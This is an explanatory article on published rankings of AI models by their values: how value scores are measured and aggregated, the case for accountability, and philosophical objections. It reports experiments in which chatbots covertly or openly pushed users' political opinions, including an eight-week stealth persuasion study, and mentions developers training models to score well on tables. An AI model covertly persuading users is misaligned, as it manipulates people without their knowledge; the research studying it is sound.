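# Publicly ranking AI models by their values: what the rankings endorse, what they reward, and the alternatives

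## How AI models come to be ranked by their values

A value ranking is a published list that orders large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, by the values their answers show. These lists rank models by political balance, moral priorities or closeness to the opinions of some population. Rankings of what models can do are far more common. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) describes two main kinds: tables based on fixed sets of test questions, and tables based on votes, in which users compare two anonymous replies and pick the one they prefer. Value rankings use both methods. A mathematics question already has a right answer, but the rater, whoever designs and publishes a value ranking, has to decide which answers earn the best score, or whether any should.

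### What the rankings measure

A model's value orientation is the pattern of priorities, preferences or political leanings in its answers and choices. When a student asks a chatbot for career advice, for example, the reply may focus on salary, fulfilment or the expectations of the student's parents. Over thousands of such replies, some considerations will come up more often than others, and anyone with the replies can count them. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this in *Values in the Wild* for Claude, which their employer, Anthropic, develops. They define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. They judge this from response patterns and make no claim about the model's inner nature. In 308,210 conversations, they found 3,307 distinct values, of which helpfulness (23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%) were the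 most common.

People who accept the same table of counts could still disagree about whether a model "really" holds values, because the answer depends partly on one's theory of mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two. Narrow dispositionalism identifies beliefs and desires with dispositions to behave and reason in certain ways, and on this view agents built from language models can have them. Psychofunctionalism bases its account of beliefs and desires on the science of human cognition, so its supporters may deny that systems with such different internal workings from ours have them.

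Researchers who run the experiments disagree too. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that value systems have emerged in models "in a meaningful sense", because larger models' choices fit a single consistent scale more closely than smaller models' do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) urges caution about words like "belief", "preference" and "goal", which studies of AI scheming often use to describe what are, strictly, observed behaviours. Researchers can still measure preferences if they take "the model prefers X" to mean "the model picks X more often".

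A ranking needs models to answer consistently, so that a score from one set of questions predicts the answers to another. In an interim note on the forum LessWrong, a researcher who signs as Tim tested this with 43,960 questions that set 3,302 values against one another. Tim fitted a ranking of the values to 90% of each model's answers, then used it to predict the other 10%. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. For four models, the rankings also predicted behaviour in longer conversations, though less well for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's top-ranked values mostly did not make it refuse less often. A ranking of a model's values can therefore predict its behaviour in new settings, but how well depends on the model and the behaviour.

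### From questions to a published table

The rater first chooses dimensions, the qualities on which models will be scored. Any quality left out at this stage cannot affect the ranking. EuroSafeAI, an academic project at the University of Toronto, uses four dimensions in its *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026): adherence to human rights principles, endorsement of democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of everyday dilemmas, uses four broad values, including "Security & Stability" and "Benevolence & Connection", partly because finer distinctions left too few cases to compare.

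The rater next writes the prompts to send to each model. Two raters measuring the same dimension can write very different prompts. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that ranks 16 values in two ways. To measure stated preferences, it asks the model which of two values is more important to uphold. To measure revealed preferences, it gives the model a dilemma and has it choose an action, then counts a win for every value that supports the chosen action and a loss for every value that supports the rejected one. The two rankings can differ for the same model.

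Raters need to ask each question more than once, because models may favour whichever option comes first and small changes of wording can change the reply. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) therefore presents every pair of items in both orders, with several rewordings and random labels. Raters must also decide whether to count refusals as neutral, count them as failures, or drop them.

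The next step is to score the answers. If the model can only pick A or B, a fixed answer key is enough. Free text needs either human raters, who are slow and expensive, or a judge model, which is a language model that scores other models' answers. A judge model may share habits with the models it scores. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label the values in conversations with Claude models, and the news site The Decoder pointed out that the judge came from the same family as the models it was judging. Spot checks by people help. In the earlier Claude study, human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation 98.8% of the time.

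The simplest way to combine a model's separate scores into one is to average them. In the top five rows of EuroSafeAI's table, each overall score equals the rounded mean of three component scores. All five models score 100 on one component, so the other two decide their order. An average can also hide a serious weakness if the model scores well elsewhere, as Sayed and Schuldt warn about leaderboards in general.

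Sorting models by score is easy but discards information. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini score 76, 75 and 74 on EuroSafeAI's table, and each one-point gap becomes a difference of one place in the ranking. The rater also chooses whether to publish margins of error, raw answers or letter grades. EuroSafeAI gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an A for 81 and Claude Opus 4.6 a B for 79, and labels its data preliminary. Once the table is published, developers can train their models to do well on it, so it becomes subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for scoring well on it.

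### The Bradley–Terry model

Many value tests consist of choices between two things, and the rater has to turn thousands of such choices into one list. Counting wins is the obvious method. *Growth First, Care Second?* takes, for each pair of values, the share of dilemmas containing both in which the model prefers the one to the other, then averages those shares for each value. A plain count of wins can mislead, however, when some items face harder opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, allows for the strength of the opposition. It gives each item *i* a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that

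$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Take three items, A, B and C, and suppose that a model compares each pair 30 times, half of them in each order. It picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and A over C 24 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce these results:

- A against B: 4/(4+2) = 2/3, or 20 wins in 30.
- B against C: 2/(2+1) = 2/3, or 20 wins in 30.
- A against C: 4/(4+1) = 4/5, or 24 wins in 30.

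Only the ratios between strengths matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would work equally well. Real choices rarely match such ratios exactly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. At the solution, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number (here 44, 30 and 16). *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) proves that its fast algorithm reaches the same unique solution as an older one by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. However, if an item wins every comparison, no finite strength is high enough for it.

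Raters often convert the strengths to Elo, the scale familiar from chess. The conversion takes the natural logarithm of each strength, shifts the results so that they average zero, and applies

$$\text{Elo}_i = 1500 + \frac{400\,\theta_i}{\ln 10}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the shifted logarithm. A, B and C come out at about 1620, 1500 and 1380. A gap of 120 points always means odds of roughly two to one.

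Chess ratings change after every game. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) uses this method to rate models separately for each user. When two equally rated models compete, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The final ratings then depend on the order of the contests. For this reason, *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds a Bradley–Terry fit, which uses all the results at once.

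One number per item cannot describe every pattern of choice. If the model in the example instead picked A over B, B over C and C over A, each 20 times in 30, every item would win 30 of its 60 contests and the fit would put all three at 1500. A model that chose at random would, on average, produce the same scores. Such cycles seem to be rare in capable models. In a study of 500 possible states of the world, Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models they tested. A single list may still miss something, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports that several orderings predict a model's choices better than one does.

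### The AI Values Dashboard

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that studies large-scale risks from AI, applies this method to well-known names in its *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2026). Models choose between prominent people, between companies and between countries, and there are lighter boards for sports and Pokémon. The main display compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The people board also has data for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

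In each question, the model must choose between two names. The people board has four questions: which of the two the model would work for and support, whose growing influence it would welcome more, which it trusts more to do the right thing, and which it cares about more. The companies board has three questions and the countries board has two, all about support, influence or trust. The model gives a brief reason and then its choice, with extended reasoning switched off and a one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant.

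Every pair appears once in each order, so if a model always picks the first name, each side gets one win and the bias cancels out. The workload grows quickly with the size of the board. A board of 50 people would have 1,225 pairs, and with two orders and four questions, each model would give 9,800 answers. Since no question repeats within an order, a score's precision depends on how many opponents the name has faced.

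The dashboard drops refusals and unreadable answers, so neither side gets a win. This seems reasonable if refusals are random, but a model might refuse to choose between two politicians and readily choose between two chief executives. The politicians' scores would then be based on fewer contests, and only on those the model was willing to answer. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the remaining wins into strengths, which the Elo formula above converts into the published scores.

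The approach is a simplified version of the one in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which treats the worth of each option as a bell curve with its own average and spread. They also varied quantities, which let them estimate exchange rates. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The dashboard doesn't ask about quantities, so its scores can't be used to estimate how many lives or dollars a model would trade. A 120-point lead for one country over another implies only that the model picks it about twice as often.

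The dashboard does not rank models or name a best one either. Each list ranks people, companies or countries by how one model chooses among them. Readers compare the models themselves, for instance by checking whether Grok 4.3 places a politician higher than GPT-5.5 does. Ranks are safer to compare across models than Elo scores, because a score is relative to the other names on the same model's list, and a model that chooses more consistently will have scores that are further apart.

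### Maps, orders and evaluative rankings

Comparisons between models reach the public in three forms that readers often confuse. The first is a map, which shows where models stand without ranking them. Mazeika and colleagues drew one from models' choices among 150 US policy proposals, and added more than 30 politicians and party averages whose preferences they had simulated with a language model. They used principal component analysis, which reduces many scores to the few directions along which the cases differ most. The models clustered together on the left, but the axes have no meaning fixed in advance, and nobody can tell from the map alone where a model ought to be. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compares the company's own models along four axes, drawn from 309,815 conversations. According to The Decoder, those axes capture only about 15% of the variation left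 after controls for task, topic and the user's own values.

An order along one dimension sorts models from more of something to less of it, such as how often they put security before exploration. Someone can publish that list without holding that either end is better. Another such list could be made from the results of *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), which measures how closely three models' rankings of policy proposals match those of citizens, using a rank correlation on which 1 means identical order. Gemma came closest in Chile (0.69) and France (0.82), and Qwen in Brazil (0.67). The direction of a score also needs checking, because a higher score can mean a worse outcome for whoever is scored. In the moral dilemmas of *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, it marks the person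 whom the model is more likely to sacrifice.

An evaluative ranking orders models from better to worse, so it needs a reference point that earns the best score, such as a political midpoint, a population's survey answers or a written code. EuroSafeAI's certificate is evaluative, with grades and an appeal to human rights and democracy. The correlations with citizens would become an evaluative ranking if a rater declared that a model ought to agree with the citizens of Brazil. The Center for AI Safety also publishes an evaluative table, on a separate AI Dashboard that covers capability and risk. According to its *AISN #72*, GPT-5.5 ranked fourth on the dashboard's risk index, behind three Anthropic models and ahead of Grok 4.2.

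Many kinds of publishers test AI models' values. The Washington Post has run its own test, and Anthropic measures its own models. Academics contribute EuroSafeAI's certificate and platforms such as the one in *Value Compass Leaderboard* (Yi, 2025), which scores models against the values of different cultures. The Center for AI Safety combines research with advocacy, according to its *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026). Individuals can also run tests cheaply. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) compared models' preferences about the long-term future with a test designed to cost less than $20 to run. Governments evaluate models too, but may keep the results private. In June 2026, US officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

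## The case for publishing rankings

Supporters of value rankings mostly argue from accountability, and mostly about politics. The argument has four steps:

1. Huge numbers of people rely on a few models for information and advice, so a lean in those models can affect many decisions.
2. Users can rarely see the lean in any single answer.
3. Developers shape the lean through training and through the standing instructions they give a model, and the public has no say in either.
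4. A simple public comparison would tell buyers what they are getting and give developers a reason to correct it.

So somebody outside the companies should test the models regularly and publish the results side by side. Rozado (2025) argues for this in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank. Rozado thinks it "suboptimal" to leave neutrality to the developers alone and wants independent organisations to monitor models continuously. Their findings would help users choose between models and give companies information they could act on. Rozado adds that the stakes will rise as models begin to take actions as well as answer questions.

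### Why outsiders would need to look

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why users miss a model's political lean. Suppose a politician's speech was well received but included some controversial claims. A sentence that ends with the applause leaves a different impression from one that ends with the controversy, though both contain the same facts. Each such choice is defensible, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many answers. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity on request. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique. A user who made only one of these requests would not have seen the difference.

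Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, scored models on such matched pairs for consistency of tone and for helpfulness. Among the leading models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average (67.5%) and Grok 4.3 the worst (48.4%). Both come from xAI, so a buyer could not have guessed the result from the company's name. The Center for AI Safety says it measures this because many users trust chatbots as objective sources of fact, and more of them now ask about elections.

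Developers may not always choose a model's political lean deliberately. Rozado found that models trained for conversation lean further left than the "base" models they start from, which have only learned to predict text. That points to the later stages of training, but Rozado allows that the people who rate answers may have introduced the lean unintentionally, or that base models' incoherent answers make their own lean hard to measure. Other choices are clearly deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company has since early 2024 trained its models on written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. The accountability argument applies whether or not the lean is intended, as long as developers can change it and outsiders can't easily check what they did. Rozado notes that cheap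 extra training can move a model to the left, the centre or the right, and that the leading companies don't disclose what their closed models learned from.

Anthropic wants a shared industry standard for measuring political bias. It argues that a model which argues better for one side, or refuses to engage with the other, fails to respect users' independence and their ability to form their own judgements. The company released its test questions and grading instructions so that others could rerun the test, and published its own scores beside four competitors'. It also concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a separate test, built around realistic ChatGPT conversations, so a buyer can't directly compare the two companies' figures. Anthropic is asking for a common test rather than a ranking, but once several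 models have taken the same test, anyone can rank them by score.

Some supporters would rank models on more than their politics. Yi, the Microsoft researcher behind the Value Compass Leaderboard, treats values as a hidden variable that could help show whether a model is safe and predict whether it will do something bad. Yi reports a clear correlation between models' value priorities and their known risks. The same scores would let people look for a model that suits their own culture. For instance, when asked whether traditional or experiential learning matters more, OpenAI's o3-mini chose experiential learning because it builds creativity, while DeepSeek R1 chose traditional learning because exams still reward it. Neither answer is dangerous, but the difference could matter to a school choosing a model for its pupils.

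### The Manhattan Institute ranking

Rozado also ranked 20 conversational models by political bias. Any single test of political bias has its own bias, so the ranking combines the results of four different measurements.

The first measure compares a model's vocabulary with that of the US Congress. From speeches made between 2010 and 2022, Rozado extracted 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used unusually often, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans did, such as "balanced budget". Each model then wrote policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and Rozado calculated how far its use of these phrases was from each party's. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical:

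$$\text{score} = \text{JSD}(\text{model, Democrats}) - \text{JSD}(\text{model, Republicans})$$

A negative score means the model writes more like a Democrat. To check the method, Rozado ran it on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias.

For the second measure, a judge model labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For the third, it labelled the tone of what each model wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists, and Rozado compared the averages for figures on the left and right. For the last, each model took three online political quizzes ten times each.

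These results come in different units, so Rozado converted each to a z-score, which in its usual form is

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

where $x$ is the model's result, $\bar{x}$ the average across models and $s$ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread. The final score is the plain mean of the four z-scores. A model one standard deviation to the left of average on three measures and one to the right on the fourth would get (−1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = −0.5. Each measure counts equally, and a zero marks the average model rather than the political centre.

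Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b ranked first, as the least biased, and xAI's Grok Beta second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was sixth, GPT-4o seventeenth and Gemini 1.5 Flash last. All 20 models leaned left. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of methods might have produced a different order. Developers have since replaced most of these models, which lends some support to the call for continuous monitoring over a single report.

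### Asking users instead

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge the political slant of AI models. Harrison (2025) describes the study in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, written for Stanford's business school, where Hall teaches. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and 10,007 US respondents compared the answers in pairs, making about 180,000 assessments. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Respondents perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's. They perceived the least in Google's, a quarter as much as in OpenAI's, although Rozado, using different methods and a partly different set of models, had ranked two Google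 models at the bottom.

The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. On the death penalty, a Google model given this instruction set out strong arguments on both sides and said that there was no widespread consensus. Respondents saw less slant in such answers, rated them as better and, on average, said they were more interested in using the model in future. If that interest is real, developers that score well on perceived slant also gain customers, and a ranking would reward something customers already want. But respondents can say they are interested in a model without going on to use it, and Hall grants that an answer can seem neutral without being correct. Hall also says that surveys this large are too expensive to repeat regularly and that AI can't yet stand in for the respondents. A leaderboard based on such surveys would therefore soon go out of date.

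### How far slant moves opinions

People need to know about a model's political lean mainly because it can influence users. In 2024 Potter and colleagues warned that leading models often push users towards particular political positions, and researchers have since tried to measure this effect in experiments. In one, University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from an ordinary, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties tended to move towards the bias of the version they talked to.

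Those researchers had added the bias on purpose. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested the lean a model has by default. Its 1,912 participants read about a 1919 general strike and student protests in 1968, in text from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. The model's summaries were accurate and nobody had asked for a slant, yet their readers' opinions afterwards were slightly more liberal than those of Wikipedia's readers (3.57 against 3.47 on a five-point scale). A deliberately liberal version moved readers about twice as far. These differences are relative to Wikipedia, which may also lean. In a statement from Yale University, Karell called the effects modest but said they could compound for frequent users.

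The newest experiment gives little support to that worry. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups after they had spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

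Eight weeks of quiet argument by the chatbot shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote, the quiet argument would move about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation about 21. The chatbot found a chance to argue in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw the policy mentioned. People whose conversations offered more chances were no more persuaded, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign of the effect growing over time.

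This weakens the first step of the accountability argument but does not eliminate it. Velez and colleagues note that an effect this small could matter in a close election. They attribute the small effect partly to how rarely people discuss politics with chatbots, and cite Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). It reported that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were also much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, where voters have less information. Political use is therefore concentrated when a model's political lean could have the most influence.

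The experiment also directly supports outside testing, because covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, where independent auditors could detect it. Velez and colleagues expect a general lean to the left or right to be easier to detect than a push on one policy.

It is less clear whether users need models to be ranked. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy topics with one of six models. The experiment found no significant overall differences between the models in how they changed people's beliefs. If that holds more widely, someone who switches from the fifth-ranked model to the second may be influenced in much the same way as before.

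### Would buyers take any notice?

There is good evidence that people respond to information about bias when they see it, although an obvious objection to rankings is that people choose a chatbot for its price or coding skill and will never look at a table of values. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, beside a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. They changed their minds 28% less than people who saw no message, argued back more and were less willing to use AI this way again. Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning roughly halved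 the effect of a persuasive chatbot.

Neither experiment tested a ranking, though. Participants saw the message just before they talked to the model, whereas readers have to look for a ranking. Rozado's proposal that developers disclose a model's measured biases to its users would be closer to what worked. Such warnings can also make people resist a correction, as in the first experiment, where ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists.

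Rankings may not need many readers to have an effect. A government department or a school system buys for thousands of people, and Rozado wants such buyers to set standards for bias in their contracts. Developers read the tables too. Anthropic runs its political test before every launch and, according to its *Election safeguards update*, is working with outside groups, including a think tank at Vanderbilt University, to get feedback. Companies that care this much about the result will probably respond to a table even if the public ignores it, though some may respond by training for the test. ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, provide a much longer record of how companies respond to being rated.

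### Would people just pick the model that agrees with them?

Rozado and Hall both worry that people would use rankings to choose models that agree with them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot, and 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a review, cites evidence that users trust and prefer chatbots that flatter them. A table that shows which way each model leans could help people who want agreement find it. Every model on Rozado's list leans left, so a committed progressive could use the list to find the models that lean furthest left, which are ranked lowest.

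How much harm this does depends on what the table measures. Phan and colleagues give a model a higher score for treating the two sides alike, and readers can't tell from a low score which side it favours. The table is therefore of little use to someone looking for a model that takes their side. Participants in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study also liked neutral answers, so people's preference for models that agree with them may be weaker when a balanced one is available.

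Users can get flattery without changing models anyway. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and found that when users state their ideology, the models' answers shift towards it. Withholding rankings wouldn't prevent this, but most rankings would also miss it, because raters usually send their questions from a blank account. For the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 people put the same election questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts just before the 2026 midterms, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. A rater who adopted this design could measure how far a model's answers shift towards each user's views, and rank flattering models lower.

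## The case against ranking values at all

Some critics think no ranking of models by their values could be sound, however carefully designed. They argue that ethics has no set of correct answers to grade against, that different values can't be added together, or that political neutrality does not exist. The second objection is the strongest. It counts against any table that merges several values into one complete order, but not against many narrower comparisons.

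### Ethics without an answer key

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. By a benchmark they mean a dataset plus a metric, which together measure how well a model performs a particular task. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark needs a ground truth, meaning correct answers to compare the model's answers with.
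2. A ground truth for ethics would require moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, and some way for us to know them.
3. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist, so researchers can't take them for granted.
4. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with whoever supplied the answers. It doesn't show that the model is ethical.

LaCroix and Luccioni object that people who build ethics benchmarks have assumed moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, without defending it. Emotivists think instead that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, and error theorists think that all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't say which view is right.

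Many of these researchers took their questions from moral dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, would act in both cases. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because pushing uses a person as a means. Philosophers wrote these cases to bring out such conflicts, so a benchmark that marks one option as correct misuses them.

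LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old. A researcher could then score a car's software by how closely its choices match the average visitor's. But the score would measure only agreement with the people who happened to play, and what people say they want doesn't settle what a car ought to do. A manufacturer might also profit from getting the ethics wrong, because customers might prefer a car that always protected them, even if the right choice were to swerve and kill the passenger.

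These objections are convincing against a benchmark that treats the average answer as the right one, but they don't apply to every test that uses dilemmas. Several of the studies described earlier use dilemmas to find out which values a model favours, which doesn't require a correct answer.

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that even if moral facts exist, no dataset could cover the endless variety of situations a model may face, and the rare ones can be the most dangerous. That is true, and a driving test can't cover every situation either. Incomplete coverage is a reason to be careful about what a score predicts, but it doesn't make the comparison meaningless.

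In the version of their paper published in 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni address the objection that an ethics benchmark might not need moral facts, since a vision system can learn to tell unicorns from horses although there are no unicorns. They answer that pictures of unicorns exist and that people broadly agree on what a unicorn looks like. They accept that someone could benchmark a model against social conventions, but they regard conventions as a highly variable substitute for ethics.

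This answer still lets raters compare models on conduct that people firmly agree about. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves note that rival moral theories often recommend the same action. Helping a user plan a neighbour's murder is wrong by almost any standard, and a rater needs no theory of moral truth to count how often each model does it. A ranking based on those counts would be good at identifying the worst models but less useful for ordering the best, which might all refuse every time.

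LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers talk about values instead of ethics and say whose values they mean. Their suggested form is "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". They offer this as a way to be transparent, but they also describe alignment as a matter of degree, so it can support a ranking. A rater could report that, of ten models tested on questions about patients' records, one followed a hospital's confidentiality code most often. Someone who thinks the code is bad could still accept that result.

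The rater still has to choose the code, and readers may forget that the result depends on it. LaCroix and Luccioni imagine a company that scores well on a Moral Machine benchmark and advertises its car as more ethical than a competitor's. Their argument is a good reason never to publish a list of the "most ethical" models, but it doesn't refute a claim about which models are closest to a named code.

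### Candour against caution

A rater who names the values openly may still have to combine them. Two values are incommensurable if they share no scale on which amounts of one can be traded for amounts of the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, distinguishes this from incomparability, where two things stand in no comparative relation. For example, there may be no unit that measures both justice and mercy, but we can still say that a fair system of punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden letting someone off a parking ticket.

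The best-known argument that some things resist ordering is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, illustrated it with a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out its general form, which applies just as well to AI models. Suppose that model A is candid. It tells users unwelcome truths, but now and then it gives out something it shouldn't. Model B is cautious. It rarely says anything harmful, but it often holds back facts that users need. A rater compares them as general-purpose assistants:

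1. After careful thought, the rater judges that neither A nor B is better overall.
2. A's developer then makes it very slightly more candid, so that it gives one more frank answer in every thousand, and changes nothing else. The new version, A+, is better than A.
3. A+ is still not better than B. One frank answer in a thousand is too little to settle a contest between such different strengths.
4. If A and B were exactly equal, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A and not better than B, so A and B are not equal.

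A is therefore not better than B, not worse, and not equal to it, so even a tie would misdescribe them. No system of scores can get all three models right. Write $s$ for the score, with higher meaning better. Since A+ is better than A, it needs $s(A^+) > s(A)$. That leaves two possibilities:

- If $s(A) \geq s(B)$, then $s(A^+) > s(B)$, which puts A+ above B and contradicts step 3.
- If $s(A) < s(B)$, the table puts B above A and contradicts step 1.

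Further testing would narrow the margins of error, but the problem would remain even if the rater in the example knew exactly how candid and how cautious each model is.

The obvious objection is that one model is better, or the two are equal, and the rater just can't tell. Chang answers with a person who tastes a sharp coffee and a fragrant tea. That person can know that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either, as it would if the two drinks were equal. Judging a model is harder than judging a drink, but Chang also describes a harder case, in which a hiring committee studies two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, and anyone who disagrees has to explain where it went wrong. This answer is persuasive but not decisive, since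 a thorough committee can still miss something.

Other philosophers, including John Broome, attribute such cases to vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, where it is neither true nor false that A is better than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes this dispute as unresolved. The rater doesn't need to resolve it, because there are no good grounds for ranking A above B whether the cause is ignorance, vagueness or something deeper.

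Many comparisons can still be made. Chang argues that a comparison is always made in some respect, and A is plainly better than B in candour. Naming a purpose can also settle which model is better, since A may be better for summarising test results for doctors and B for answering young children's questions. Extreme cases are often easy too. A superbly cautious model is better overall than one whose only merit is a trace of candour. And A+ is better than A on any reasonable view, because it is better on one dimension and no worse on the other.

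Chang uses the extreme cases to argue that A and B are comparable. If A is made worse a little at a time, B eventually becomes clearly better. If no single small change can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then A and B must have been comparable from the start. Chang calls such pairs "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Critics dispute the reasoning, but even if Chang is right, a rater still can't put A and B in order.

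Buyers can choose a model without a complete ranking. Raz holds that when neither of two options is worse than the other, a person can reasonably choose either. A buyer could rule out every model that is clearly worse than another available one, then choose any of the rest.

How much this objection weakens a published table depends on what its scores combine. EuroSafeAI's averages let a point gained on one component cancel a point lost on another, and somebody would have to defend treating those points as equal in value. Rozado's ranking also averages four results, but Rozado intends them all as measurements of political bias. The objection would apply only if they turned out to measure different things that people value separately.

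### Can one model be more neutral than another?

Rankings of political bias may avoid the problem of combining values, but they assume that a model can be more or less neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no model can achieve it. The midpoint between left and right is a political position. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from biased data and biased human raters, and a model that is neutral on average can still give slanted individual answers.

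Fisher and colleagues follow Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so they don't treat the idea of a "most neutral" model as a category error. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system, and one to the full range of systems that people use.

| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
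| Answer | Refusal | Declining to respond | Withholds useful information |
| Answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | Can confuse users or hint at a view |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer may still persuade |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Treating users and comparable topics alike | Ignores individual needs |
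| System | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own leaning | Can entrench existing views |
| System | System transparency | Documenting the system's leanings | Reveals bias without removing it |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Offering systems with different leanings | Contradictory answers can confuse users |

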